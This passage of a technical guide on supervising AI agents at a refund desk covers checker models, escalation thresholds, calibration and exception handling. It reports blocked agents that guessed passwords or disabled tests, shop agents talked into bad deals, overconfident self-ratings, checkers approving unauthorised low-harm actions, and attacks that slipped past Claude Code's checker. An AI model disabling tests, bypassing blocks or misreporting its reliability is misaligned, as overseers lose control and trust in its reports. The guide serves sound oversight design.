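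A refund desk should not copy that last provision, because a customer can't authorise a payment to themselves the way a programmer can authorise changes to their own code. The retailer's checker should use the customer's message to identify the request, and only the retailer's policy to decide whether to allow it.

Auto mode in Claude Code has one built-in hard denial, which covers sending code or secrets outside the company. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that a user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command personally. Companies can add their own hard denials, but these are sentences that a model interprets, so it can miss a case. For actions that must never run, Anthropic recommends a fixed rule that blocks them before the model is consulted. It gives similar advice about limits that a user states in conversation, such as "don't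 push", because the software may drop that message when it condenses a long session.

After a block, the agent can look for a safer way to do the task. If the checker blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in total in one session, auto mode pauses and a person has to approve actions. In March, Anthropic wrote that a session with nobody available to approve actions would end at that point. According to the current documentation, the agent instead continues without the blocked action. Most refund conversations involve only one payment, so the retailer would probably do better to pass a case to a person after the first block.

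Auto mode blocks an action if the checker gives no usable answer, which can hide a broken checker. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave guardrail models 160 requests, half of them permitted. When they asked the small model Qwen3.5-9B for a structured explanation with its verdict, 117 to 124 of its answers were unusable, depending on the run. Each unusable answer blocked an action, so the checker seemed very strict when it was mostly failing to answer. Forcing the output into a fixed format made every answer usable.

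### How often auto mode is wrong

A false alarm blocks a legitimate action, and a miss lets a forbidden one through. Anthropic has published its own measurements of both, along with results from the safety company Apollo Research. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the first independent test, which used deliberately vague tasks. Yang and colleagues later reused those tasks.

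| Test of auto mode | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | 0.4% | Not measured |
| 52 real overeager actions | Not measured | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Not measured | 5.7% |
| Apollo's synthetic attacks, before and after changes | Not measured | 12%, then 7% |
| Ji and colleagues, actions the checker saw | 31.9% | 70.3% |
| Yang and colleagues, 76 actions | 37% | 54% |

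The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. It also reflects a choice to add a second pass, which removed most of the false alarms but let more overeager actions through. The quick first pass alone missed 6.6% of these actions but raised false alarms on 8.5% of ordinary calls. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but treated something the user said as consent to it.

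The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Apollo shared successful attacks and Anthropic gave the checker more information about the systems it protects. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the checker caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught, which suggests that the improvement extended beyond the attacks Apollo had shared. Anthropic warns that 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic. It also can't be compared with the 17% from March, which came from a different kind of case. According to the same August post, auto mode blocked many more dangerous commands than 1,053 paid testers did.

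The much higher miss rates come from tasks with unclear limits, because a checker can hardly enforce a limit that nobody has stated. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old files from certain experiments, and the agent also deletes a colleague's files. The answer key forbids this, but the user never specified whose files to delete. Yang and colleagues found that 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had looked up.

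The researchers then added the missing limits to each request, naming the permitted owner, component and environment, and gave the checkers the same actions again.

| Checker | Misses before | Misses after | False alarms before | False alarms after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20% to 26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

When the agents themselves received the stated limits, none proposed a forbidden action in 384 attempts. The researchers took these limits from the answer key, so they were complete, whereas a firm's own description will have gaps. Stating the limits still helped much more than using a stronger checking model. With a stronger model, Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the new model refused to answer and the software counted each refusal as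 a block. In another test, Claude Code's false alarms on 224 legitimate actions rose from 23 to 134.

The checkers also give different answers when asked the same question again. Claude Code's checker judged the same 24 forbidden actions three times and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

Some forbidden actions never reached the checker. In Ji and colleagues' test, 36.8% of all changes were edits inside the project folder, which auto mode approves without a check. Including these edits raises the miss rate to 81%.

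OpenAI's figures for Codex look better than Yang and colleagues' results, partly because OpenAI tested different cases. Its checker approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved and denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. Yang and colleagues also found a flaw in how the Codex checker weighs risk. In one run with stated limits, the checker rated 30 actions as poorly authorised and of medium risk, then approved 16 of them, usually noting that the harm would be small or reversible. A refund checker could approve a $15 goodwill payment that no policy allows for the same reason. Its instructions should therefore tell it to block any payment that lacks permission, however small.

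### What false alarms cost the refund desk

A checker that wrongly holds 1% of the 9,200 automatic decisions made each day would lengthen the human queue from 800 cases to 892, and reviewing the extra 92 would cost $460. Auto mode's 0.4% rate would add about 37 cases a day. The 8.5% rate of its first pass alone would add 782, almost doubling the queue.

Whether a second model is worth using depends on how many decisions are wrong. Suppose the checker misses 17% of the wrong decisions and flags 1% of the correct ones.

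| | 1% of decisions are wrong | 0.1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions per day | 92 | 9 |
| Caught by the checker | 76 | 8 |
| Correct decisions held | 91 | 92 |
| Cost of reviewing all held cases | About $840 | About $500 |
| Losses avoided at $50 each | About $3,800 | About $380 |

The checker breaks even when about 12 of the 9,200 decisions are wrong. This assumes that reviewers correct every error they see, and it leaves out the cost of running the model. In both columns, more than half of the held cases are fine, so reviewers will get used to finding nothing wrong.

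False alarms also add up within a case. If the checker examined five tool calls for each refund, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, it would wrongly hold nearly 5% of cases, or about 450 a day. The retailer should therefore check only the call that moves money or changes a record.

### When both models make the same mistake

A second model helps only if it catches errors that the first one makes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept something false:

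$$\text{both wrong} = p_1 p_2 + \rho \sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two error rates, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors. Suppose 1,000 customers make claims that the retailer should refuse. The agent would accept 10% of these claims, and the checker, judging alone, would accept 5%. If their errors are unrelated, 5 of the claims get past both, but if the checker makes only mistakes that the agent also makes, 50 get past both.

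The paper's measurements fall between these extremes. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge true and false statements, and read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. With one method, the average correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. At those correlations, about 29 and 22 of the 1,000 false claims would get through. Halving the checker's error rate to 2.5% would help slightly more than changing family, letting about 19 through. In the experiment itself, changing family hardly mattered. Two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false statements, compared with 8.9% for two models from different families, and a second method showed a slight difference in the other direction.

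Better models may have more errors in common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that errors become more similar as models improve. The size of the effect on refund decisions is uncertain because they are very different from exam questions.

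Each additional checker can block legitimate work. Jing and colleagues tested combinations of models on 1,215 access requests, approving a request only if every model did. Adding the larger Qwen3.5-27B as a second check on the weak Qwen3.5-9B removed 260 of 261 wrong approvals, along with 8 correct ones. Adding OpenAI's guardrail model Safeguard as a check on Qwen3.5-27B removed one wrong approval and 171 correct ones.

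### An AI manager for an AI shopkeeper

Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs tried a form of model oversight in a real shop. In Project Vend, an agent called Claudius sold snacks and other goods to Anthropic's staff. It lost money at first, partly because customers talked it into bad deals. For the second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the companies added an AI manager, Seymour Cash, which set targets and ruled on financial requests. Both agents ran on the same model.

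Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of items given away halved. But Cash approved Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it denied them. It denied more than 100, so it must have approved more than 800. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both give up the whole price of an item, while a discount usually gives up only part. Some of those refunds and credits may have been justified. Still, Anthropic concluded that Cash didn't help much and may have been a hindrance.

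The two agents also missed the same legal problem. An engineer asked the shop to fix a price in advance for a large quantity of onions in January, and both agents were ready to agree. A staff member then pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts for onions.

Written procedures worked better than the manager. Anthropic instructed Claudius to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before quoting either to a customer. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but both were more realistic, and Anthropic counts this among its most effective changes. The procedure made Claudius look up facts, whereas the manager mostly gave a second opinion based on the facts Claudius already had. Anthropic also introduced newer models and better tools during this phase, and its staff grew tired of haggling, so it's hard to say how much each change contributed.

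Andon Labs still runs businesses in which a lead agent acts as chief executive over others that handle purchasing, customer messages and logistics (Fortune, 2026). Dividing the work this way may be more useful than having a manager agent approve requests. Anthropic thinks a separate agent for custom merchandise did well in Project Vend partly because its role was clearly distinct from Claudius's.

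Given the shift from discounts to refunds, the retailer has reason to count discounts and store credits, as well as refunds, toward its fixed $500 limit. Otherwise, a lenient agent can give away the same money in another form.

### Choosing a rule, a model or both

If a policy has an exact test and the firm holds the data, a fixed rule is better than a model. Jing and colleagues tested models on 1,215 access requests whose correct answers came from policy engines, and the best model made 11 mistakes. A model is useful when the answer depends on what somebody meant or what a piece of text reveals.

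| Policy | Check |
|---|---|
| Refunds must not exceed the price paid | Fixed rule |
| Refund only if the customer wants money back | Model |
| Customer data must not leave the company | Fixed rule on where messages can go, then a model to read them |

When a firm uses both rules and a model, the rules should run first, because they are fast and the model can't override their denials. The model then checks the actions that the rules allow and can hold any of them. Auto mode works the same way, except that an action matching a narrow "allow" rule skips the model. This saves time, but Anthropic notes that such a rule can let through a harmful variant of a command that the rule's author didn't foresee. For refunds, an "allow" from the policy engine should only send the case on to the model.

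Some companies already combine model checks with other safeguards. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, reports that engineers at the vehicle-software company Nuro ban the most dangerous deletion commands. The payroll company Gusto limits what its agents can access before auto mode judges any action, and one of its engineers still checks each step by hand when working on live systems. Anthropic likewise advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

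The checking model also needs written limits on what the agent may do. The refund checker's instructions could state that the agent may refund or replace only the items the customer is complaining about, and only in the way the customer asked.

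## Deciding which cases the system should not settle alone

The retailer passes 800 of its 10,000 daily refund requests to a person, and the benefit of those reviews depends on which 800 it picks. Some requests meet a fixed trigger, such as a refund above $500, which applies no matter how confident the agent is. Others meet an estimated trigger, which depends on how likely the agent is to be right. Examples include low confidence and a request unlike any the retailer has tested the agent on.

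### Fixed triggers

| Trigger | Example at the refund desk |
|---|---|
| High value | The refund is above $500 |
| Irreversible action | The money would go to an account the retailer can't reclaim it from |
| Missing data | The order database doesn't respond |
| Legal sensitivity | The customer writes that the cracked blender cut her hand |
| Request for a person | The customer asks to speak to somebody |

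Fixed rules can check a decision's value, whether it can be reversed and whether data is missing. Recognising an injury claim or a request to speak to a person requires a language model or a list of phrases, and either will miss some cases.

When customers ask for a person, the agent may also escalate cases whose outcome staff can't change. *XYEval* (2026) reproduces a simulated airline conversation in which a customer demands compensation for a completed flight. The agent knows that the policy forbids it, but transfers the customer as soon as he insists on a supervisor. The benchmark treats this transfer as a failure. A retailer might reasonably disagree, since some customers have a legal right to human review and others will leave if nobody talks to them. The retailer should at least record why each case was escalated, so that transfers made because a customer insisted aren't mistaken for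 cases where the agent was unsure. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) has agents give a category when they decline to decide, such as insufficient evidence, a policy conflict or a limit of authority. A rise in one category can then be a sign of a missing tool or an unclear policy.

Customer frustration is a poor trigger for handing a case to a person because it comes too late. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao in August 2024, with 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats. Some workers supervised an AI agent that handled standard problems, and software alerted them when a chat was going wrong. Workers who took over after an alert about a problem beyond the agent's ability maintained service quality. Taking over helped less when the alert was about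 an annoyed customer, and workers then sent fewer messages and did less to find a solution. Annoyed customers are presumably harder to satisfy whoever helps them, but timing seems to matter too, because quality fell less when workers stepped in early on their own initiative. The refund agent should therefore hand over a case when it first lacks a fact or a tool, before the customer has to complain.

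### Act, notify or ask first

A trigger does not have to stop the action. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions into three tiers by their impact and how easily someone can undo them. The dollar amounts below are invented.

| Tier | AWS's criterion | Refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Low risk and reversible | Refunds up to $100 |
| Act and notify | Medium risk | Refunds from $100 to $500, which an employee sees the same day |
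| Ask first | High risk or irreversible | Refunds above $500, and any case that meets another fixed trigger |

Notifying an employee is useful only if they have time to read the notices and can still do something about a mistake. If the retailer sent staff notices about all 9,200 automatic decisions, nobody would read them.

In AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, fixed rules assign the risk tier, and a language model's opinion is at most an extra input that those rules check again. Otherwise, a customer could write a message that gets the model to classify a $4,000 refund as low risk. The same guidance suggests a stricter baseline in which every financial transaction needs approval, so a person would have to review every refund request. AWS also describes standing approvals, where a reviewer approves a narrow pattern once and later actions that match it go ahead.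 The retailer could give standing approval to refunds of up to $500 to the original card, with an expiry date so that somebody has to reconsider it.

### When a review is worth its cost

Within the limits that the fixed triggers set, the retailer can work out when to escalate from two costs. Suppose the agent's proposed decision has a probability $p$ of being right. Letting it act has an expected cost of $(1-p) \times 50$ dollars. A review costs $5, assuming for now that the reviewer is always right. Review is therefore cheaper when

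$$(1-p)\times 50 > 5, \quad\text{which means}\quad p < 1-\frac{5}{50} = 0.90.$$

In general, the system should escalate a case when the probability that its decision is correct is below 1 − (review cost ÷ error cost). If a review costs $5 and an error costs $20, this threshold is 0.75. The threshold is lower when reviewers are busy, because each extra case delays the others, which raises the cost of a review above $5.

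The engineer C. K. Chow published essentially this rule in 1957 for machines that recognise printed characters. Such a machine could decline to read a smudged letter instead of guessing, which became known as the reject option. Chow worked out how likely a guess must be to be correct before the machine should give it. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) applies the rule to language models and proves that no other threshold gives a lower expected cost, provided the probabilities are accurate.

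Asking the customer may be cheaper than either acting or paying for a review. If a question costs $1 in delay and the answer settles the matter, the same formula gives a threshold of 0.98, so the agent should ask the customer with the cracked blender whether she wants a refund or a replacement unless it is at least 98% sure which she wants. This doesn't work for suspected fraud, because a dishonest customer will lie. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) uses similar arithmetic to decide when a robot should carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse. It assigns a penalty of 1 to a needless question, 5 to acting on an ambiguous instruction and 20 to acting on an unsafe one. If the only doubt is whether an instruction is clear or ambiguous, the robot acts when it is more than 83% sure that the instruction is clear. If the instruction might be unsafe, the robot needs to be about 95% sure that it is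 safe.

### What overconfidence costs

Suppose the agent gives its decision a 95% chance of being right, but such decisions are right only 85% of the time. The case is above the threshold, so the agent settles it and takes a 15% chance of a $50 error. That has an expected cost of $7.50, while a review would have cost $5. Underconfidence also costs money. If the agent gives a decision an 85% chance when such decisions are right 95% of the time, the case goes to a reviewer for $5, although settling it automatically would have cost $2.50 on average.

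To find such errors, the retailer has to check the agent's calibration, which is how well its stated confidence matches its actual accuracy. Employees establish the right answer for a random sample of cases, including ones the agent settled, and group them by the confidence the agent gave. The results for 1,000 cases might look like this:

| Stated confidence | Cases | Agent right | Actual accuracy |
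|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 880 | 871 | 99% |
| About 0.95 | 40 | 34 | 85% |
| Below 0.90 | 80 | 56 | 70% |

If the retailer applies the 0.90 threshold to stated confidence, it escalates 8% of cases. If it uses actual accuracy instead, it also escalates the middle group, about 400 cases a day. Reviewing those cases costs $2,000 a day and avoids $3,000 in expected losses. However, 34 correct out of 40 is weak evidence that the group falls below the threshold, since its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 71% to 93%. With 340 correct out of 400, the range would be about 81% to 88%, clearly below the threshold. The retailer should therefore check more cases near the threshold, where the results could change which cases it escalates.

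Some systems don't use probabilities. *LEASH* (2026) describes agents that hand a chosen share of computer tasks to a stronger model, using thresholds on a score that only has to rank riskier tasks above safer ones. This approach would suit a refund desk that can review 800 cases a day, but the retailer wouldn't know whether the 801st case was also worth reviewing.

### When the reviewer may be wrong too

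Reviewers also make mistakes, which makes escalation less valuable. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives the threshold for an agent that can hand a task to a stronger but fallible model. The same formula works for a person:

$$\text{threshold} = \text{reviewer's accuracy} - \frac{\text{review cost}}{\text{error cost}}$$

If the retailer's reviewers are right 95% of the time, the threshold drops from 0.90 to 0.85, because a review costs $5 plus an expected $2.50 for the reviewer's mistakes. For the case that was truly 0.85, review and automation then have the same expected cost.

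A reviewer's accuracy also varies from case to case. Someone looking at a photograph of a cracked blender might be right 98% of the time. If a customer claims that a parcel never arrived, the reviewer may know nothing the agent doesn't, and be right only 80% of the time. The thresholds would then be 0.88 and 0.70. If the agent is 75% sure in both cases, it should send the blender claim to a person and settle the parcel claim itself.

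Learning to defer, a method that David Madras and colleagues named in 2018, uses past cases to train a model that decides which new cases to pass to a human reviewer. The firm needs past cases for which it knows both the right answer and what a reviewer decided. The model can pay, refuse or pass each case on. When it passes a case on, training counts the review cost against it, plus the error cost if the reviewer got that case wrong. The model therefore learns to escalate cases where people do better than it does. The method needs human decisions on ordinary cases too, but reviewers normally see only the difficult ones. The model also goes out of date when the reviewers change.

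### How eight models decided when to escalate

Instead of calculating a threshold, a firm could tell its agent to escalate when unsure. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight language models decide when to escalate. They used records of human decisions in five areas: hotel bookings that guests kept or cancelled, loan approvals, judgements of whether Wikipedia comments were toxic, film ratings, and dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save. A model's answer counted as correct if it matched the human record, so on loans it had to predict the lender's decision, even if that decision was unwise.

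Each model first made a prediction, then saw it again and chose to act on it or escalate. Most prompts included a hint about accuracy, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 were approved. The researchers compared cases with different accuracies to estimate each model's implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it escalates half the time. They report the car dilemmas separately because ethical dilemmas are not a typical task for an agent. Every model tested on these dilemmas escalated at least 68% of them.

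In the other four areas, the implicit thresholds ranged from about 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold over 100% means that, on the fitted trend, the model would escalate most cases even if it were always right. Neither model size nor family predicted the threshold. GPT-5-nano's was 91%, far above the larger GPT-5-mini's, while Qwen3.5-9B's was 56% and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B's was 81%. None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the prompts didn't state any costs. But if a retailer lets the model decide when to escalate, switching models could make the queue for human review several times longer or leave it nearly empty.

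The researchers then removed the hints and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. The model was overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and test condition, or 66%. Averages hid some errors. GPT-5-mini's estimate averaged 80%, and its actual accuracy was 78%, but its estimates were as much as 38 points too low on loans and 27 points too high on toxic comments.

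Next, they told two of the models that a wrong decision costs four times as much as escalating, so a model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75%. They also let the models reason for longer.

| Correct choices to act or escalate | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Stated costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

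Finally, they trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that read the accuracy from the hint, calculate the expected cost and compare it with the cost of escalating. The trained model made the right choice in 98% to 100% of cases, including on film ratings, which it hadn't been trained on. Without the hints, its score on hotels and loans fell to about 84%, and to between 48% and 68% when errors cost four times as much as escalating. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure, which was usually too high. The training therefore taught it to apply a formula that ordinary software can already apply. The retailer would still have to find out how accurate the agent is on each kind of case.

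The study has other limits. Every task had two possible answers, the costs were fixed and known, and the tests with extra reasoning used only 50 scenarios per condition. The models were also small or old by late 2026.

### Do newer models judge better?

Newer models solve more problems, but they aren't reliably better at declining when they should. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models 15,000 questions, half of which they should have declined because the information was incomplete or contradictory. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly and declined 62% of the others, while the older GPT-5 answered 61% correctly and declined 80%. When errors were weighted by how serious they were, GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly below GPT-5. Gemini 3.6 Flash got the best overall score because it declined 92% of the questions it should have, although it answered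 only 62% of the answerable ones correctly. In a further test of four models, reasoning raised accuracy but made all four decline less often when they should have.

Stated penalties also seem to have little effect on whether models answer. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) offered ten models one point for a right answer, nothing for declining, and a penalty of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. At the highest penalty, a model should answer only when its answer is at least 99% likely to be right, but the models still answered almost everything. The researchers then applied the formula for this threshold outside the models, to their stated confidence. On the hardest exam, this improved all ten models' scores under high penalties, but every score was still below the zero they would have earned by declining every question, because their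 stated confidence was too high.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that confidence predicted when each of the four models it tested would decline to answer. This contrasts with the previous finding but is compatible with it, because a model can decline the questions it is least sure of and still fail to decline more of them when errors become more serious.

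Some newer models still overrate their own work, though not all do. On programming tasks in *AgentTime* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by an average of 20 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol also overestimated its scores, while Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its own by more than 10 points. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models predicted their success on command-line tasks before starting, and on one benchmark they overestimated it by 13 points (GLM-5.2) to 38 points (Qwen3.5-9B). *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and Arora, 2026) reports an extreme case, in which ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra gave itself an average chance of 62% on 87 open mathematics problems and solved 10%. The model had picked those problems because it thought it could probably solve them, which would exaggerate any overconfidence. Open mathematics problems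 are also far less routine than business decisions such as refunds.

Agents can also have clear evidence that they need help and carry on anyway. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on software repairs and blocked their work, for instance by making the files read-only. When only outside help could rescue a run, the agents found enough evidence of this 98.6% of the time. Yet 34% of the runs continued until they used up their 80 steps, and some agents guessed passwords or disabled tests. When the researchers added a tool for handing over to a person, with instructions on when to use it, the share that ran out of steps fell to 6.7%. One model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, used the tool in only 20% of these runs. In a separate test, a simple program that watched for signs of a block and reminded this model of its options raised the share of runs it handed over from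 16% to 43%.

These results suggest that the retailer should give its agent an easy way to escalate, but have ordinary software make the final comparison with the threshold. Fin, which sells customer-service agents, first had a language model decide when to escalate. It then looked for alternatives, partly to get faster decisions and more control over the thresholds.

### Setting a threshold from an error limit

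A firm may prefer to set a limit on errors and let past cases determine the threshold. Conformal risk control, which Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates and colleagues introduced in 2022, does this without assuming that the agent is well calibrated. At the refund desk, it would take five steps:

1. The retailer chooses a limit, for example that at most 1% of all requests may end in a wrong automatic decision.
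2. It draws 1,000 recent requests at random, and employees establish the right answer to each.
3. The agent decides the same requests and gives each decision a confidence score.
4. For each possible threshold, software counts the wrong decisions that score high enough to go through. Call this number $k$.
5. The retailer picks the lowest threshold for which

$$\frac{k+1}{1{,}000+1} \le 0.01,$$

which allows at most 9 errors in the sample. The formula adds 1 to $k$ because the next request, which nobody has checked, might also be an error.

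The method guarantees that the next request has at most a 1% chance of ending in a wrong automatic decision, averaged over the samples the retailer might have drawn. At 10,000 requests a day, that means at most 100 errors a day on average, at a cost of $5,000. If the agent's scores are poor, the guarantee still holds, but the retailer has to escalate more cases. The guarantee doesn't apply to any particular day, customer or group, and an unlucky sample can produce a threshold that allows an error rate above 1%.

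The limit also counts errors as a share of all requests, including those that people decide. If the retailer escalated half of its 10,000 requests, 100 errors among the rest would be 1% of all requests but 2% of automatic decisions. *RADE* (2026) therefore tracks both the share of requests the system answers itself and the average loss from errors among those answers.

The guarantee holds only if new requests come from the same mix as the sample. A new product line, a new version of the model or a scam that spreads online can change that mix. Fraudsters are a particular problem because they can learn which claims go through and send more of them. Derner notes that conformal guarantees don't hold when the domain changes. His own method, which uses calibrated probabilities instead, also did less well in new domains. With settings fitted to household instructions, it clearly beat the alternatives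 in all 18 comparisons on household tasks, but in only 9 of 18 with the same settings on two other kinds of robot work.

The retailer should therefore draw a new sample regularly, and always after changing the model. It can also send every request about a new product line to a person until it has checked enough of them. It shouldn't rely on low confidence to identify these cases, because the agent's confidence may be just as high for products it has never seen.

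### Costs that an average hides

The $50 error cost combines two different mistakes. Suppose that seven errors in eight are false claims that the retailer pays, at $40 each, and the eighth is an honest customer it refuses and loses, at $120. The average is $50, but the thresholds are different:

| Proposed decision | Cost if wrong | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | $40 | 0.875 |
| Refuse | $120 | 0.958 |

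A single threshold of 0.90 sends reviewers too many payments and too few refusals. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, point out that a threshold can't be calculated if one of the costs is missing, and they train small models to detect the missing cost and decline to decide. For example, a retailer can't calculate a threshold if it has never estimated the cost of wrongly refusing a customer.

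A language model could estimate how serious each error would be, but only roughly. When Lei and colleagues had people and language models rank 1,500 questions by how serious a mistake would be, the rankings had a correlation of 0.71. Telling models to consider the risk before answering didn't reliably improve their choices.

Rare, large losses are harder to handle with a threshold. If a wrong refund costs $5,000, the agent needs to be 99.9% sure. To confirm that level of accuracy, the retailer would have to check several thousand similar cases, which it may not have. Conformal risk control has the same problem. To keep the average loss below 50 cents a request when a single error can cost $5,000, the method needs about 10,000 checked cases, even if the agent makes no mistakes in them. A fixed trigger that sends every case that could cost more than $500 to a person reduces this to about 1,000,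 and so protects the retailer where its probability estimates are least reliable.

An agent can also be well calibrated overall but wrong much more often for one group of customers. Suppose it gives each of 1,000 customer decisions a 95% chance of being right, and 950 are right. It was right for 97% of the 900 customers who wrote in English, but for only 77% of the 100 who used a translation tool. Each decision about the second group has an expected cost of $11.50, so all 100 should have gone to a person.

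The retailer can detect this only by checking calibration separately for each group, with enough cases from the smaller groups. Escalating the whole group would reduce the errors, but those customers would wait longer than everyone else. In the long run, it would be better to find out what the agent misreads in translated messages and fix it.

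## What happens to an exception: pausing, retrying, handing over and undoing

Once a trigger has removed a case from the agent, the right exception flow depends on what went wrong and which steps the agent has already taken. A database fault may clear if the system waits ten minutes, but waiting won't resolve doubts about a $900 refund.

### Five kinds of exception

*Workflow Exception Patterns* (Russell, van der Aalst and ter Hofstede, 2006) sorts the exceptions that business software can detect into five types. The paper long predates AI agents, but the types fit a refund desk well.

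| Type | Refund case | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Failed step | The payment system returns an error | Find out whether the money went, then retry |
| Missed deadline | Nobody has opened a held refund after two hours | Give the case to a substitute |
| Unavailable resource | The order database is down, or the only approver is ill | Wait for the database, or use another approver |
| Outside event | The customer's bank reverses the original payment while the refund waits | Cancel the refund, or the customer gets the money twice |
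| Broken constraint | The refund would exceed the price paid | Deny it and tell the agent why |

A full response to an exception covers what to do with the affected step, what to do with the rest of the case, and how to repair any effects. Russell and colleagues list 15 options for the first and 3 for each of the others, which makes 135 combinations, though many don't apply to a given type of exception. When the bank reverses the payment, for example, the retailer would cancel the refund, drop the message confirming it, and recall any replacement already sent.

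Few products could do much of this in 2006. Most of the eight workflow systems and languages the researchers examined could react to a missed deadline, but none could handle an unavailable resource. Those products are long out of date, but research on agents has a similar gap. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, found that only 27 of 435 works offered a way to roll back an agent's actions.

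A firm can write specific responses only for exceptions it expects. For any others, the system should stop, save the case and send it to a person.

### Saving the case

When the policy engine holds the second $450 refund on the espresso machine, the software has to save the proposed call with its exact values, the facts the engine checked, and every step the agent has taken.

Common toolkits for building agents already do part of this. *Human-in-the-Loop Approvals* (Holloran, 2026) describes how a developer using OpenAI's toolkit can mark a tool as needing approval. When the agent calls that tool, the run stops and returns its state, which the firm can store for hours and then use to resume from the same point.

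The software should also save a note before each outside action, not only after it. Otherwise, a crash between the payment and the note would leave no record that the retailer might have paid.

### Retrying without paying twice

Suppose the agent submits the $40 blender refund and the payment system doesn't reply. The agent can't tell whether the payment failed or only the reply got lost. If it tries again, the customer may receive $80. The fixed rules may not catch the second refund while the order database is out of date, and they also don't catch repeated partial refunds. If the retailer had agreed to return $10 for a scratch, a second $10 refund would bring the total to only $20, well within the $40 price.

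The usual remedy is to make the payment idempotent, which means that sending the same request twice has the same effect as sending it once:

1. The retailer's software gives the refund a fixed ID and saves it before contacting the payment system.
2. The payment system saves the ID and the result in the same step as the payment.
3. If the same ID arrives again, the payment system returns the saved result and pays nothing.

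*Agent libOS* (2026) credits an earlier system, RIFL, with suppressing duplicates in this way. The payment and its record have to be saved together, because a crash after the payment was saved but before the record was would let a retry pay again. If the payment system doesn't support such IDs, the retailer should check whether the first payment went through, and send the case to a person if it can't find out.

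Holloran suggests using the ID of the agent's tool call. This works for a double click or a repeated approval, but it can fail if the software restarts the agent from a point before the call. The agent may then write a new call with a new ID. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that restoring a saved state can repeat outside actions unless the software has recorded which ones already took effect. The retailer can instead build the ID from its own case number, so a given refund has the same ID however often the agent asks for it.

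Only temporary errors are worth retrying. A busy payment system may respond a few seconds later, but retrying a payment to a closed card account won't help. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) presents a recovery system that uses error codes and a language model to distinguish temporary errors from permanent ones. It waits between attempts to avoid overloading a service that is already having problems. If the retries fail, a language model looks for another tool that could do the same job. At a refund desk this might mean paying a different card, so any alternative has to pass the same checks as the original call.

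During a long outage, the software should hold failed transactions until the system recovers rather than escalate them. If the payment system is down for ten minutes, up to about 150 automatic refunds could fail. Sending them all to reviewers would almost triple that hour's queue of 80 cases, and the reviewers couldn't issue the refunds either.

### A retry loop that cost $50,000

Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a September report from Google's security consultancy, describes a case with no attacker involved in which nothing stopped an agent from retrying (summarised in Churchill, 2026, *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*). The agent investigated anomalies in a global financial-services provider's accounting ledger. It came across a corrupted null value (a null normally marks an empty field), and the formatting tool it called to deal with the record failed. The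 agent kept trying to correct the record, and in under an hour it made more than 15,000 paid calls, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions.

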